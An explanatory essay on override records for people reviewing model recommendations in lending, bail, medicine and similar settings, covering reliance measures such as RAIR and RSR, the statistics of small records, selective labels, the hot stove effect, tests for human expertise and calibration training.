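# Showing reviewers their override records: does it teach them when to trust themselves over an AI model?

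## What an override record is and what a reviewer could learn from it

Banks, courts, hospitals and shops use models to make a first judgment about a case, and many of them have a person check that judgment before anyone acts on it. The model may be a one-page points formula or a large AI system. The person, called the reviewer, may accept the model's recommendation or replace it. An override is a final decision that differs from the recommendation.

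An override record is a tally of one reviewer's past overrides, showing how often the reviewer was right and how often the model was. Without one, reviewers rarely learn how their overrides turned out. A reviewer who sees the record might learn which kinds of case to keep deciding alone, or might instead conclude that the model is usually right and stop overriding it.

### The loan officer and the score

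A credit scoring model scores each loan application, and the bank sets a cutoff for approval. A loan officer can override the result in either direction. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, defined a rate for each direction in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). The high-side override rate is the share of applicants above the cutoff whom the bank declines, and the low-side rate is the share below the cutoff whom it approves. If 2,000 people score above the cutoff and officers decline 100 of them, the high-side rate is 5%.

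The OCC also sorted overrides by reason. A policy override follows management's special rule for a type of application. An informational override rests on something the score leaves out, such as the applicant's large deposits at the bank. An intuitive override rests on gut feeling. Banks were to report all overrides by reason, track how the resulting loans performed, and phase out the overrides that showed no benefit. Some banks sent applicants in a middle band of scores, say 190 to 210, to an analyst and then left that band out of their override analysis. The OCC objected, and a reviewer would have reason to as well, since personal judgment matters most in marginal cases.

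Later guidance kept the idea. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), the federal deposit insurer's version of rules that two other agencies had issued in 2011, told banks to "track and analyze override performance". It treated frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model needed rebuilding. Both passages tell bank management to use the tally to judge the model and limit overrides. Neither suggests that the officer who made the overrides might learn from them.

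The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded both the 1997 bulletin and the 2011 guidance in April 2026. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still calls for banks to compare model outputs with outcomes, but it does not mention overrides and does not cover generative or agentic AI.

*The value of Man in AI and Man*, a set of slides on small business lending, describes a lender whose officers made all the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020 and whose AI system made them all from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then brought the officers back and let them approve applicants the AI had rejected. One reason was to reach clients for whom "soft" information, the kind that does not fit on an application form, might matter more.

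### Meehl's broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl asked the underlying question in the title of a 1957 paper, "When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?" Meehl had already reviewed studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and in nearly all of them the formula had done as well or better. But there are exceptions, and Meehl's example of one has become standard. A formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. An acquaintance who has just heard that the professor has a broken leg would be right to override the formula.

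The example works because the fact is decisive and the formula has no place for it. Meehl advised going against the formula when the case is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom". In the loan office, the informational override is the closest to a broken leg, and the intuitive override is the kind Meehl distrusted. The officer has to tell them apart on the spot, and an imagined decisive fact can be just as convincing as a real one. A tally of outcomes by reason could show whether overrides based on known deposits turn out well and those based on a bad feeling turn out badly.

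Judging case by case can help only if the model fails in recognizable kinds of case. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a model's random errors, which follow no pattern that a person could spot, from its systematic ones. If all the errors are random, the best policy is always to follow whichever is better on average, the person or the model.

### One thousand cases

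Suppose a model and a reviewer answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The model gets 900 right, and the reviewer, working alone, gets 850 right. They disagree on 150 questions. Because the answers are yes or no, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The model is right on 100 of these questions and the reviewer on 50. They agree on the other 850 questions, and both are right on 800 of them and wrong on 50.

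A reviewer who always follows the model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, or 90%. One who overrides it at every disagreement gets 850 right, or 85%, the same as the reviewer's accuracy without the model. The second reviewer's record reads "right in 50 of 150 overrides", and the obvious lesson is to stop overriding the model.

Now sort the disagreements into two types that the reviewer can recognize in advance.

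| | Disagreements | Reviewer right | Model right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type A | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Type B | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| All | 150 | 50 | 100 |

If the reviewer overrides the model in type A and follows it in type B, the total correct is 800 from the agreements, 40 from type A and 80 from type B. That makes 920, or 92%, which beats the model, the reviewer, and the policy that the overall record suggests, with no change in the reviewer's skill. The overall figure of one in three combines type A, where the reviewer is right in two of every three disagreements, with type B, where the reviewer is right in one of every nine.

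There is a quicker way to the same total. Each good override (the reviewer was right) adds one correct answer to the model's 900, and each bad override takes one away:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{900 + \text{good overrides} - \text{bad overrides}}{1000}$$

With 40 good and 20 bad overrides, that again gives 920. The same calculation shows that overriding in a given type of case helps whenever the reviewer is right in more than half of the disagreements of that type.

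(The half holds only if both errors cost the same, and in lending they usually don't. Say that type A consists of low-side overrides, that a good one earns the bank 1 unit of interest and that a bad one loses 4 units of principal. Type A then yields 40 units and costs 80, and the reviewer would have to be right 80% of the time just to break even. A researcher interviewed in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) accordingly advises lenders to look at how each type of error shifts when people and models work together, as well as at overall accuracy. The rest of the arithmetic counts all errors alike.)

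A reviewer could learn from the record in which types of case to trust their own judgment over the model's, but they have to be able to recognize each type before the outcome is known. "Applicants with large deposits at this bank" is a usable type. So is "cases where I felt sure", provided that the reviewer is well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches the share of their judgments that prove right. "Cases where I turned out to be right" is not usable, because the reviewer can identify those cases only afterwards. Finer types also contain fewer cases, so luck has more effect on the results, and for some decisions the outcome is never known.

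### Two measures of reliance

A count of overrides is not enough to show whether a reviewer overrides the model in the right cases. Schemmer and colleagues offer two measures, both of which require the reviewer to judge the case alone, then see the model's advice, then decide.

When a question has two possible answers, the reviewer's first judgment, the model's advice and the reviewer's final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues drop the four in which the first judgment and the advice match, because if the reviewer then keeps that answer, nobody can tell which of the two they relied on. In the remaining four, the reviewer and the model disagree. The reviewer under-relies on the model by keeping a wrong answer when the advice is right, and over-relies on it by giving up a right answer when the advice is wrong. In the other two combinations,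 the reviewer ends up right, either by switching to the model's answer or by keeping their own.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of the first pair in which the reviewer rightly switched, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of the second pair in which the reviewer rightly held firm:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{reviewer first wrong, model right, reviewer switched}}{\text{reviewer first wrong, model right}}$$

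$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{reviewer first right, model wrong, reviewer held firm}}{\text{reviewer first right, model wrong}}$$

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1. In the 1,000 cases, the denominators are 100 for RAIR and 50 for RSR, whatever the reviewer does. A reviewer who overrides only in type A cases has an RSR of 40/50 and an RAIR of 80/100, so 80% on each. The table below compares the policies. Its last row is the average for a reviewer who overrides in 60 of the 150 disagreements, chosen at random.

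| Policy | Overrides | Good | Bad | Accuracy | RSR | RAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Override at every disagreement | 150 | 50 | 100 | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Never override | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Override in type A only | 60 | 40 | 20 | 92% | 80% | 80% |
| Override in a random 60 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 88% | 40% | 60% |

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 online participants, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each participant judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with advice from a model, and the researchers chose the reviews so that the model was right in half of them. Some participants saw only the model's verdict, while others also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. Highlighting raised RAIR from 29.59% to 38.87%, while RSR went from 71.87% to 69.45%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers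 concluded that highlighting had not merely made people follow the model more often, because then RSR would have dropped as well.

That reasoning is right, but the evidence is thin. The rise in RAIR only just reached significance (p = 0.05), and the fall in RSR may be real even though it was not significant. Participants who saw the highlights ended at 56.30% accuracy, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

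### Telling independence from deference

The same reasoning gives a test for any feedback about overrides. Feedback builds well-placed independence, the habit of overriding only where one's own judgment is better, if reviewers make fewer bad overrides but keep making good ones. If they make fewer of both, the feedback hastens deference, the habit of following the model regardless of who is more likely to be right. When feedback builds well-placed independence, RAIR should rise and RSR should hold steady.

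Not every good override has to survive. A reviewer who learns to override only in type A gives up the 10 good overrides in type B, because type B also contains 80 bad ones. The comparison should therefore be between the share of good overrides that remains and the share of bad ones. If this reviewer started by overriding at every disagreement, they keep 80% of the good overrides and 20% of the bad ones. A reviewer who drops the same number of overrides at random keeps 40% of both.

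Those two reviewers each went from 150 overrides to 60, so a manager who watched only the override rate would think both had responded equally well to feedback, though one ends at 92% accuracy and the other at 88%. Making 60 overrides among these disagreements could produce any accuracy from 84% (all 60 bad) to 94% (50 good and 10 bad). Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) work out the general case in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. For example, if seven of ten recommendations are right, a reviewer who follows seven of the ten may get 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct, depending on which seven.

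The override rate is informative only when it is very high. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if a model is 90% accurate, a reviewer who overrides more than 20% of its recommendations cannot be more accurate than the model. The model makes only 100 errors in 1,000 cases, so if the reviewer overrides 201 of them, at least 101 of those overrides must be wrong. Below that limit, the rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer is more accurate than the model.

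Researchers often report measures closely related to the override rate. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two of them. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the model's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the model's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found each of these fractions in eight. They point out that neither fraction accounts for whether the advice was correct. Ten of the 22 experiments used RAIR and nine used RSR. Raees and Papangelis also note that researchers have seldom tracked how people's reliance develops over time, which a test of feedback has to do.

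Final accuracy can mislead in the same direction, though it looks like a better measure. The reviewer who overrides at every disagreement gets 85% of final decisions right. Learning when to override and when to follow the model would add seven points, but following the model every time would add five without the reviewer learning anything about the cases. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that an intervention can raise accuracy solely by getting people to follow the model more. An experimenter who finds that feedback improved decisions therefore still has to check what happened to the good overrides. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) observes that past research has often measured reliance on good advice and reliance on bad advice separately, whereas appropriate reliance requires getting both right at once.

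The five points are worth having. If there is no recognizable type of case in which the reviewer is right in more than half of the disagreements, deference is the correct lesson, and Meehl would have expected it to be the usual one. But a reviewer who has stopped overriding no longer catches the broken-leg cases, and adds no new overrides to the record that could show the advice had gone out of date.

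The test also needs data that an ordinary override record doesn't contain. A bank's files show when an officer overrode the score, but not when the officer had the right answer in mind, saw the score and gave in. Those are the cases that would reveal deference. To record them, the bank would have to have the officer enter a judgment before seeing the score. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real workplaces have no such step, and that people may anchor on their first answer. In one image-classification experiment that they reanalyzed, participants who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice followed it less often and made less accurate final decisions than participants who saw it at once.

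## What a personal record can and cannot show

Suppose a reviewer has overridden a model in 40 yes-or-no cases and was right in 24 of them, or 60%. Overriding improves accuracy if more than half of the overrides are right, so this reviewer's overrides have helped so far. But 40 flips of a fair coin have about a 13% chance of producing 24 or more heads, so the record could easily be luck.

### How much 40 overrides can tell

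Statisticians express this kind of doubt with a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that captures the true rate 95% of the time. For a reviewer who got a share $\hat p$ of $n$ overrides right, one standard version, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

If a reviewer was right in 24 out of 40 overrides, the 95% confidence interval for their true success rate runs from about 45% to 74%. The reviewer could therefore be doing harm by overriding, or could be beating the model in nearly three out of four disagreements.

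How many overrides would settle it? If the reviewer's true rate is $p$, the number needed to tell it from 50% is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A true rate of 60% takes 194 overrides to detect at those settings. With only 40, the chance of detecting it is about one in five. A true rate of 70% takes 47 overrides and a true rate of 55% takes about 780, because halving the gap from 50% roughly quadruples the number needed. The reviewer in the 1,000-case example who overrides only in type A makes 60 overrides per 1,000 cases, so reaching 194 would take more than 3,200 cases. The count starts again if someone replaces the model before then.

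Sorting overrides by type of case increases the number needed. Five equally common types need 194 overrides each, or 970 in all, and a type that accounts for one override in ten reaches 194 only after 1,940 overrides. Sorting also makes it more likely that a reviewer will have a good record in some type by luck. If a reviewer does no better than a coin flip in any of 20 types, with 40 overrides in each, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one type will show 27 or more correct overrides.

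Extreme types are the exception. In type B, the reviewer was right in one disagreement out of nine, and about a dozen overrides are enough to distinguish that rate from one half. So a short record can reveal a very bad or very good habit, but confirming a modest skill takes a much longer one.

### Borrowing from colleagues' records

A small record means more when there are others to compare it with. Say that a bank's reviewers are right in 35% of their overrides on average, and that their true rates vary from person to person in the way that a Beta(7, 13) distribution describes. A beta distribution is a curve over all the possible rates between 0 and 1. In the arithmetic, this one works as if every reviewer arrived with 20 imaginary overrides, 7 right and 13 wrong. The reviewer's own results go on top:

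$$\frac{7 + 24}{20 + 40} = \frac{31}{60} \approx 52\%$$

Two-thirds of that estimate comes from the reviewer's own 60% and one-third from the group's 35%. The reviewer's own share grows as the record does:

| Own record | Raw rate | 95% interval, own record only | Estimate after pooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% | 43% |
| 24 of 40 | 60% | 45% to 74% | 52% |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% | 58% |

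Before seeing any of this reviewer's overrides, the bank would have estimated about an 8% chance that the reviewer's overrides are right more than half the time. After seeing that 24 of 40 were right, it would estimate about 60%, which is still far from certain.

The difficult part is choosing the starting distribution. Luck makes colleagues' raw records vary more than their true rates do, and whoever fits the distribution has to correct for that. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) made this kind of correction before estimating what share of bail judges do better than an algorithm when they override it. The colleagues also have to be comparable, because pooling a specialist in farm loans with generalists will make the specialist look worse than they are.

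Pooling also encourages new reviewers to defer to the model. Someone who gets 6 of their first 10 overrides right receives an estimate of 43%, which is below the break-even point and suggests they should override less. That is sound advice for most people with that record but wrong for the rare skilled reviewer, and we can't distinguish them without more evidence.

### When half is the wrong bar

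A success rate of one half is the break-even point for overrides only if there are two possible answers and both kinds of error are equally harmful. With more answers, the reviewer and the model can both be wrong. Suppose a doctor and a model choose among five diagnoses and disagree 100 times. The doctor is right in 40 of these cases, the model in 25 and neither in 35. The doctor is wrong more often than right but should still override the model, which is right in only 25 cases. The reviewer's success rate has to be compared with the model's in the same disagreements, so the record has to include both. For quantities, such as next week's sales, the comparison is between the sizes of the reviewer's and the model's errors.

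Unequal costs move the bar as well. If a good override gains $G$ and a bad one loses $L$, overriding pays when the reviewer's success rate exceeds

$$\frac{L}{G+L}$$

The lender who earned 1 on a good low-side override and lost 4 on a bad one had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In medicine, the break-even rate depends on the direction of the override. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, consider a case in which missing a disease is five times as bad as a false alarm. A doctor who overrules a model's "healthy" gains 5 if right and loses 1 if wrong, so the break-even rate is 1/6. For overruling "ill", the gain is 1 and the loss is 5, which raises the rate to 5/6.

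Now split the record of 24 out of 40 by direction:

| Override | Made | Right | Gained | Lost | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From "healthy" to "ill" | 20 | 8 | 40 | 12 | +28 |
| From "ill" to "healthy" | 20 | 16 | 16 | 20 | −4 |

The doctor is right 40% of the time in the first row and 80% in the second, but the overrides in the second row are the ones that do harm. Feedback that gave only the success rates would teach the doctor to favor those harmful overrides.

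### What never gets into the record

A record of overrides leaves out the model's errors that the reviewer accepted. In the 1,000-case example, the reviewer who overrides only in type A is right in 40 of 60 overrides. The model made 100 errors, so this reviewer also accepted 60 wrong answers. A timid reviewer who overrides five times and is right every time has a perfect record but 90.5% accuracy, compared with 92% for the first reviewer, who made 20 bad overrides. The number of good overrides minus bad ones is therefore a better score than the success rate.

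Other overrides are counted in the tally, but nobody can score them as right or wrong. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem*, the paper that named it, uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes facing the same problem as a student consultant to a small-loans company. When a loan officer had approved an applicant whom the AI system would have rejected, the company could use repayment data to see who was right. It had no such data when the officer had rejected an applicant whom the system would have approved, because no loan was made.

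A bank can score approvals that override the model, which the OCC calls low-side overrides, but not rejections, which it calls high-side overrides. An officer might have 40 overrides, made up of 25 approvals and 15 rejections, with 15 of the 25 approved borrowers repaying. If every rejected applicant would have repaid, the officer was right in 15 of 40 cases, or 38%. If every one would have defaulted, the officer was right in 30, or 75%. That range is about as wide as the confidence interval for 24 of 40, but it has a different cause, and more data does not narrow it. The range would still be 38% to 75% for an officer with 4,000 overrides in the same proportions.

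The gap is also likely to affect how officers behave. D'Amour notes that the visible errors mostly hurt the lender, while the invisible ones mostly hurt the applicant. Feedback on outcomes can reveal mistakes only among an officer's approvals, so an officer who wants a clean record can turn down every doubtful applicant.

There is a partial remedy. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyze a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that decided at random in which bail hearings the judge would see an algorithm's recommendation. The missing outcomes cancel out when one compares the two groups. To see how, take 100 defendants in each group, and let $M$ be the unknown number in each who would offend if released. Random assignment makes $M$ the same in both, apart from chance. (The figures here are invented.)

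- Without the recommendation, the judge releases 75, of whom 15 offend. Of the 25 others, $M - 15$ would have offended, so the judge was needlessly strict with $40 - M$. Total errors: $15 + 40 - M = 55 - M$.
- With it, the judge releases 70, of whom 12 offend. Of the 30 others, $M - 12$ would have offended, so the judge was needlessly strict with $42 - M$. Total errors: $12 + 42 - M = 54 - M$.

Nobody knows either total, but they differ by one error whatever $M$ is. In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The method compares two ways of working over many cases, so a judge can't use it to find out which overrides were mistakes. It gives only a range for a policy of always following the algorithm, which nobody tried in the trial.

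Even when the outcome is known, it may be a poor guide to whether a single decision was good. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes the general objection to scoring decisions by results, that much depends on events outside the decision maker's control. An officer who approves ten applicants, each with a 90% chance of repaying, should expect one default, and a message that reports it as a failed override could lead the officer to regret a good decision. Such luck averages out over hundreds of cases, which is a reason to prefer a tally to reports on single cases.

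Finally, the model's answer may have changed the reviewer's mind before the reviewer recorded a judgment. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate in view. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. Accuracy improved overall, but experts gave up a correct first judgment for wrong advice at a rate of about 7%, and an override record would contain none of those cases.

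The people whom the model sways most may also be the ones who most need the feedback. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed the same brain scans with and without AI markings. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the markings but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. With three readers in each group, this is suggestive at best, but if the pattern holds, a novice's override record leaves out far more of their unaided judgment than an expert's does.

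### The hot stove effect

Besides being incomplete, the record can become biased, because reviewers act on it. A reviewer who is right in 60% of disagreements overall has a 17% chance of seeing four or fewer successes in their first ten overrides. If they stop overriding as a result, they add no new overrides to the record, so nothing corrects the mistake.

Overconfidence from a lucky start corrects itself because the reviewer keeps overriding and sees more results, whereas an unlucky start can lead a reviewer to stop overriding and so stop learning. A reviewer whose overrides are right only 35% of the time has about a 9% chance of getting six or more of the first ten right. After 40 more overrides, that reviewer can expect a record of around 20 out of 50.

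Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat that sits on a hot stove lid once and then won't sit on a cold one either. They argued that people and firms who repeat what worked will be biased against any option that at first looks worse than it is. They proposed that this bias could explain why people avoid risky and novel options even if they don't dislike risk.

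To see the size of the bias, suppose 1,000 of these reviewers are each truly right in 60% of their overrides. Those who get four or fewer of their first ten right stop overriding, and the rest go on to 100 overrides. About 166 stop, with records that average 36%, and the other 834 finish with an average just above 60%. The average record across the whole group is 56%, although every reviewer's true rate is 60%. One in six has stopped overriding, even though it would gain them 20 correct answers per 100 disagreements on average.

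Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if a disappointing start makes people try the option less often rather than stop completely. In one example, an option's results average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Learners try it twice, then ten more times if those results were good on average and only once more if they were bad. Their final estimates average −0.14, and 59% of them think the option is worth less than zero. This happens because ten new results outweigh a lucky start, while one new result does little to offset an unlucky one. Even ideal Bayesian learners, who give small samples the right weight, mostly end up underestimating the option, though their errors average out across the group.

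This is a serious problem for feedback about overrides. Reviewers who should have kept relying on their own judgment can start deferring to the model, even when their records are accurate and they reason correctly from them.

One protection is to wait longer before judging the record. Denrell and March observe that slower adaptation weakens the bias but also makes people persist longer with bad options. If nobody may draw conclusions before the 40th override, the chance that a 60% reviewer will see a success rate of 40% or less drops from 17% to under 1%. But the 35% reviewer has to make 30 more overrides than under the first rule, for a net loss of about nine cases.

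*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* describes a related problem. It gives a mathematical model of someone who supervises a machine in repeated decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy, and who learns whether the machine was right only by going ahead. The supervisor may keep overruling the machine regularly without ever deciding which of them is better, or may settle on the mistaken belief that the machine is better.

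### Writing down the first answer

The hot stove effect depends on having no record of what reviewers would have decided when they follow the model. If reviewers enter their judgment before seeing the model's answer, every disagreement counts toward their record, whether or not they override. The unlucky reviewer with four successes in ten can then defer to the model every time and still learn how often their own judgment is right when the two disagree. Over the next 90 disagreements, they can expect to have been right in 54, which would bring their record to 58 out of 100 and give them reason to start overriding again. Their only loss in the meantime is the correct overrides they didn't make.

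The person's own first answer, which RSR and RAIR already require, has another use. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that one can use it to work out how well the best possible combination of person and AI would have done, and compare the actual decisions with that.

The remedy only partly works when outcomes are observed selectively. A loan officer finds out whether an applicant repays only if the loan is approved. An officer who follows the model therefore sees outcomes for high-side disagreements, where the officer would have rejected the applicant and the model approves, but not for low-side disagreements, where the officer would have approved and the model rejects. Overriding the model has the opposite effect. An officer who sometimes follows the model and sometimes overrides it gets some evidence on both kinds of disagreement, provided that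 the choice doesn't depend on how sure the officer feels.

A first answer shows a reviewer's own judgment only if they give it before seeing any of the AI's output. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of a product moved people's ratings much more when they came before other users' reviews than when they came after, while the reviews had the same effect in either position. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, one version of the software withheld the AI's findings until the radiologist had made a provisional decision. Everyday software is often less strict, and a "first" reading made after seeing the AI's output is already a reaction to the model. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how researchers learned mid-study that the AI's "normal" tag was already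 visible in the list of waiting cases, and that some radiologists were choosing which viewer to use partly based on the tag.

Giving a first answer takes time, and reviewers who know they are about to see the model's answer may not try very hard. Asking for a first answer in a random fifth of cases would reduce the burden. In the 1,000-case example, this would still record about 30 disagreements, but it would take about 6,500 cases to record 194 disagreements.

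### Do reviewers know anything the model doesn't?

A poor record doesn't prove that the reviewer has nothing to add. A doctor may notice something important that isn't in the model's data and still be less accurate than the model overall because their other judgments are inconsistent. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for whether an expert has such additional information, even if the expert is less accurate overall. The test finds pairs of cases that look identical in the model's data and checks whether the expert can tell them apart.

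The test pairs cases that have the same inputs and counts the expert's errors. For each pair, a coin flip then decides whether to swap the expert's two decisions, and the errors are counted again. This shuffle is repeated many times, say 1,000. If the expert knows nothing beyond the inputs, the real decisions should do no better than the shuffled ones. The share of shuffles that do at least as well as the real decisions is approximately the p-value.

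Alur and colleagues tested this on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. They compared doctors' decisions about whether to admit each patient with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which assigns points based on nine facts such as pulse and hemoglobin. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have caught 98% of the patients who turned out to need the hospital, compared with 99% for the doctors. That rule was right in 60% of all cases, compared with 55% for the doctors. Based on those figures, a manager might well tell the doctors to follow the score.

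The test instead indicated that the doctors were using information beyond the nine facts. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine, swapping the two patients' decisions usually changed nothing, because they had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In the 44 pairs where the swap mattered, it would have made things worse in 42 and better in 2. If the doctors had known only the nine facts, the split should have been about 22 to 22. The additional information may have been whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score ignores. The result doesn't depend on how one weighs missed patients against needless admissions, since every swap that matters adds or removes one of each.

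I would not be surprised if a hospital wanted to run this on each doctor separately, but

 the numbers don't allow it. Only 44 pairs in 1,000 carried any information, so a doctor who had seen 70 of these patients would supply one or two. The test judges a group. It also needs cases with matching inputs, which are easy to find with nine simple facts and very hard to find with X-ray images, and it assumes that the expert's decision doesn't itself change the outcome.

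Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, deal with the matching problem by loosening it. They sort cases into groups within which no model of a chosen class can predict the outcome to any useful degree, and then check in each group whether the expert's judgment still goes with the outcome. Where it does, adding the judgment reduces the best model's average squared error by at least

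$$4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, \hat Y)^2$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $\hat Y$ is the expert's judgment and the covariance measures how closely they move together within the group. (There is also a small allowance for imperfect sorting.) In a group where half the patients are ill and the doctor is right about 70% of the ill and 70% of the healthy, the covariance is 0.10. The best any of the models can do is to say 50% for everyone, for a squared error of 0.25, and the doctor's opinion brings that down to 0.21.

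In an X-ray task, human readers were no better than the models on average, but the readers' judgment improved predictions for groups that made up nearly 30% of patients. These groups can be identified before the outcome is known, when a reviewer has to decide whether to override. Because the method pools cases from many readers, it can find such groups much sooner than one person's record could.

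However, better predictions don't always mean better decisions. Shah and colleagues wrote partly in reply to this line of work. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disease at 10%, a radiologist's reading raises it to 30%, and the hospital treats patients only above 50%. The reading improves the prediction but doesn't change the decision. If missing the disease is five times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should treat above 1/6, or about 17%, and the same reading changes the decision from not treating to treating.

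They tested this with five radiologists and a chest X-ray model on five conditions, or 25 reader-condition combinations. When false alarms and missed diseases were weighted equally, the readings that most improved the prediction also tended to most improve the decision (an average correlation of 0.48). When a false alarm counted five times as much as a missed disease, the reading never improved the decision in 18 of the 25 combinations. Even among the cases where reader and model disagreed most, an average of 97.4% had readings that didn't improve the decision. The study had only five readers, and it took the majority view of the other four as the truth in each case. But the difference between improving a prediction and improving a decision doesn't depend on the sample, and it favors the override record in one respect. An override is by definition a changed decision, so a tally of overrides,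 weighted by what each one gained or lost, counts only knowledge that the reviewer used.

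## Calibration training: teaching people how often they are right

A reviewer who can't sort cases by subject can still sort them by how sure they feel. That helps only if they are right more often when they feel more sure. Psychologists have been trying since at least the 1950s to teach people how well their confidence matches their accuracy. The usual method is to ask for a probability with every answer, then show people how often they were right when they said 70%, 80% or 90%.

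### Three people who are right 70% of the time

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and say how sure they are of each answer. All three get 70 right. Ana says 70% every time and Ben says 90% every time. Cara says 90% on 50 questions and gets 45 of them right, then says 50% on the other 50 and gets 25 right.

Ana and Cara are perfectly calibrated, since their confidence matches how often they are right, while Ben is overconfident by 20 points. Only Cara gives higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, an ability called discrimination, or resolution among forecasters.

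The Brier score reflects both. If $f$ is the stated probability and $d$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is the average squared gap over all $N$ answers, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum (f - d)^2$$

Each of Ben's right answers costs 0.01 and each wrong one costs 0.81, for an average of 0.25. The score also splits into parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \bar d(1-\bar d) + \text{calibration error} - \text{discrimination}$$

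Here $\bar d$ is the overall share of right answers, so the first term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three people. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the share of answers they got right at that confidence. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and $\bar d$.

| | Confidence | Right | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
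| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | always 70% | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | always 90% | 70 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cara | 90% or 50% | 70 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

A teacher could make Ben's confidence ratings like Ana's by telling him to say 70% where he now says 90%, but no such instruction would make Ana's ratings like Cara's, because Ana doesn't know which of her answers are doubtful.

Suppose all three use a model that is right 80% of the time on both halves of Cara's questions. Ben thinks he is better than the model, so he overrides it whenever they disagree and gets 70 right. Ana knows she is worse, so she always follows it and gets 80. Cara keeps her own answer on the 50 questions where she is 90% sure and follows the model on the rest, which gives her 45 + 40 = 85. Better calibration would take Ben from 70 to 80, but only by teaching him to defer, and a reviewer needs discrimination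 to score higher than the model.

### Calibration feedback in the laboratory

In the classic study, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980), participants completed 11 sessions. In each session, they answered 200 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and gave the probability that each choice was correct. They then received several scores and a graph of their confidence against their accuracy, and discussed the results with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. Calibration clearly improved, but almost all of the improvement came from the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The gain carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. Discrimination did not improve, according to the review in Stone and Opel's *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (2000).

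People who learn that fast have probably learned something simple, such as to say 75% where they used to say 90%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's follow-up, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), supports this. It compared 15 of their 24 trained participants, three months to a year after the training, with 12 untrained people on 500 questions, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. The untrained group said they were 100% sure of 22% of their answers and got 85% of those right. The trained group said they were 100% sure of only 10% of their answers and got 96% of those right. The trained group also did better on the overall measure of calibration.

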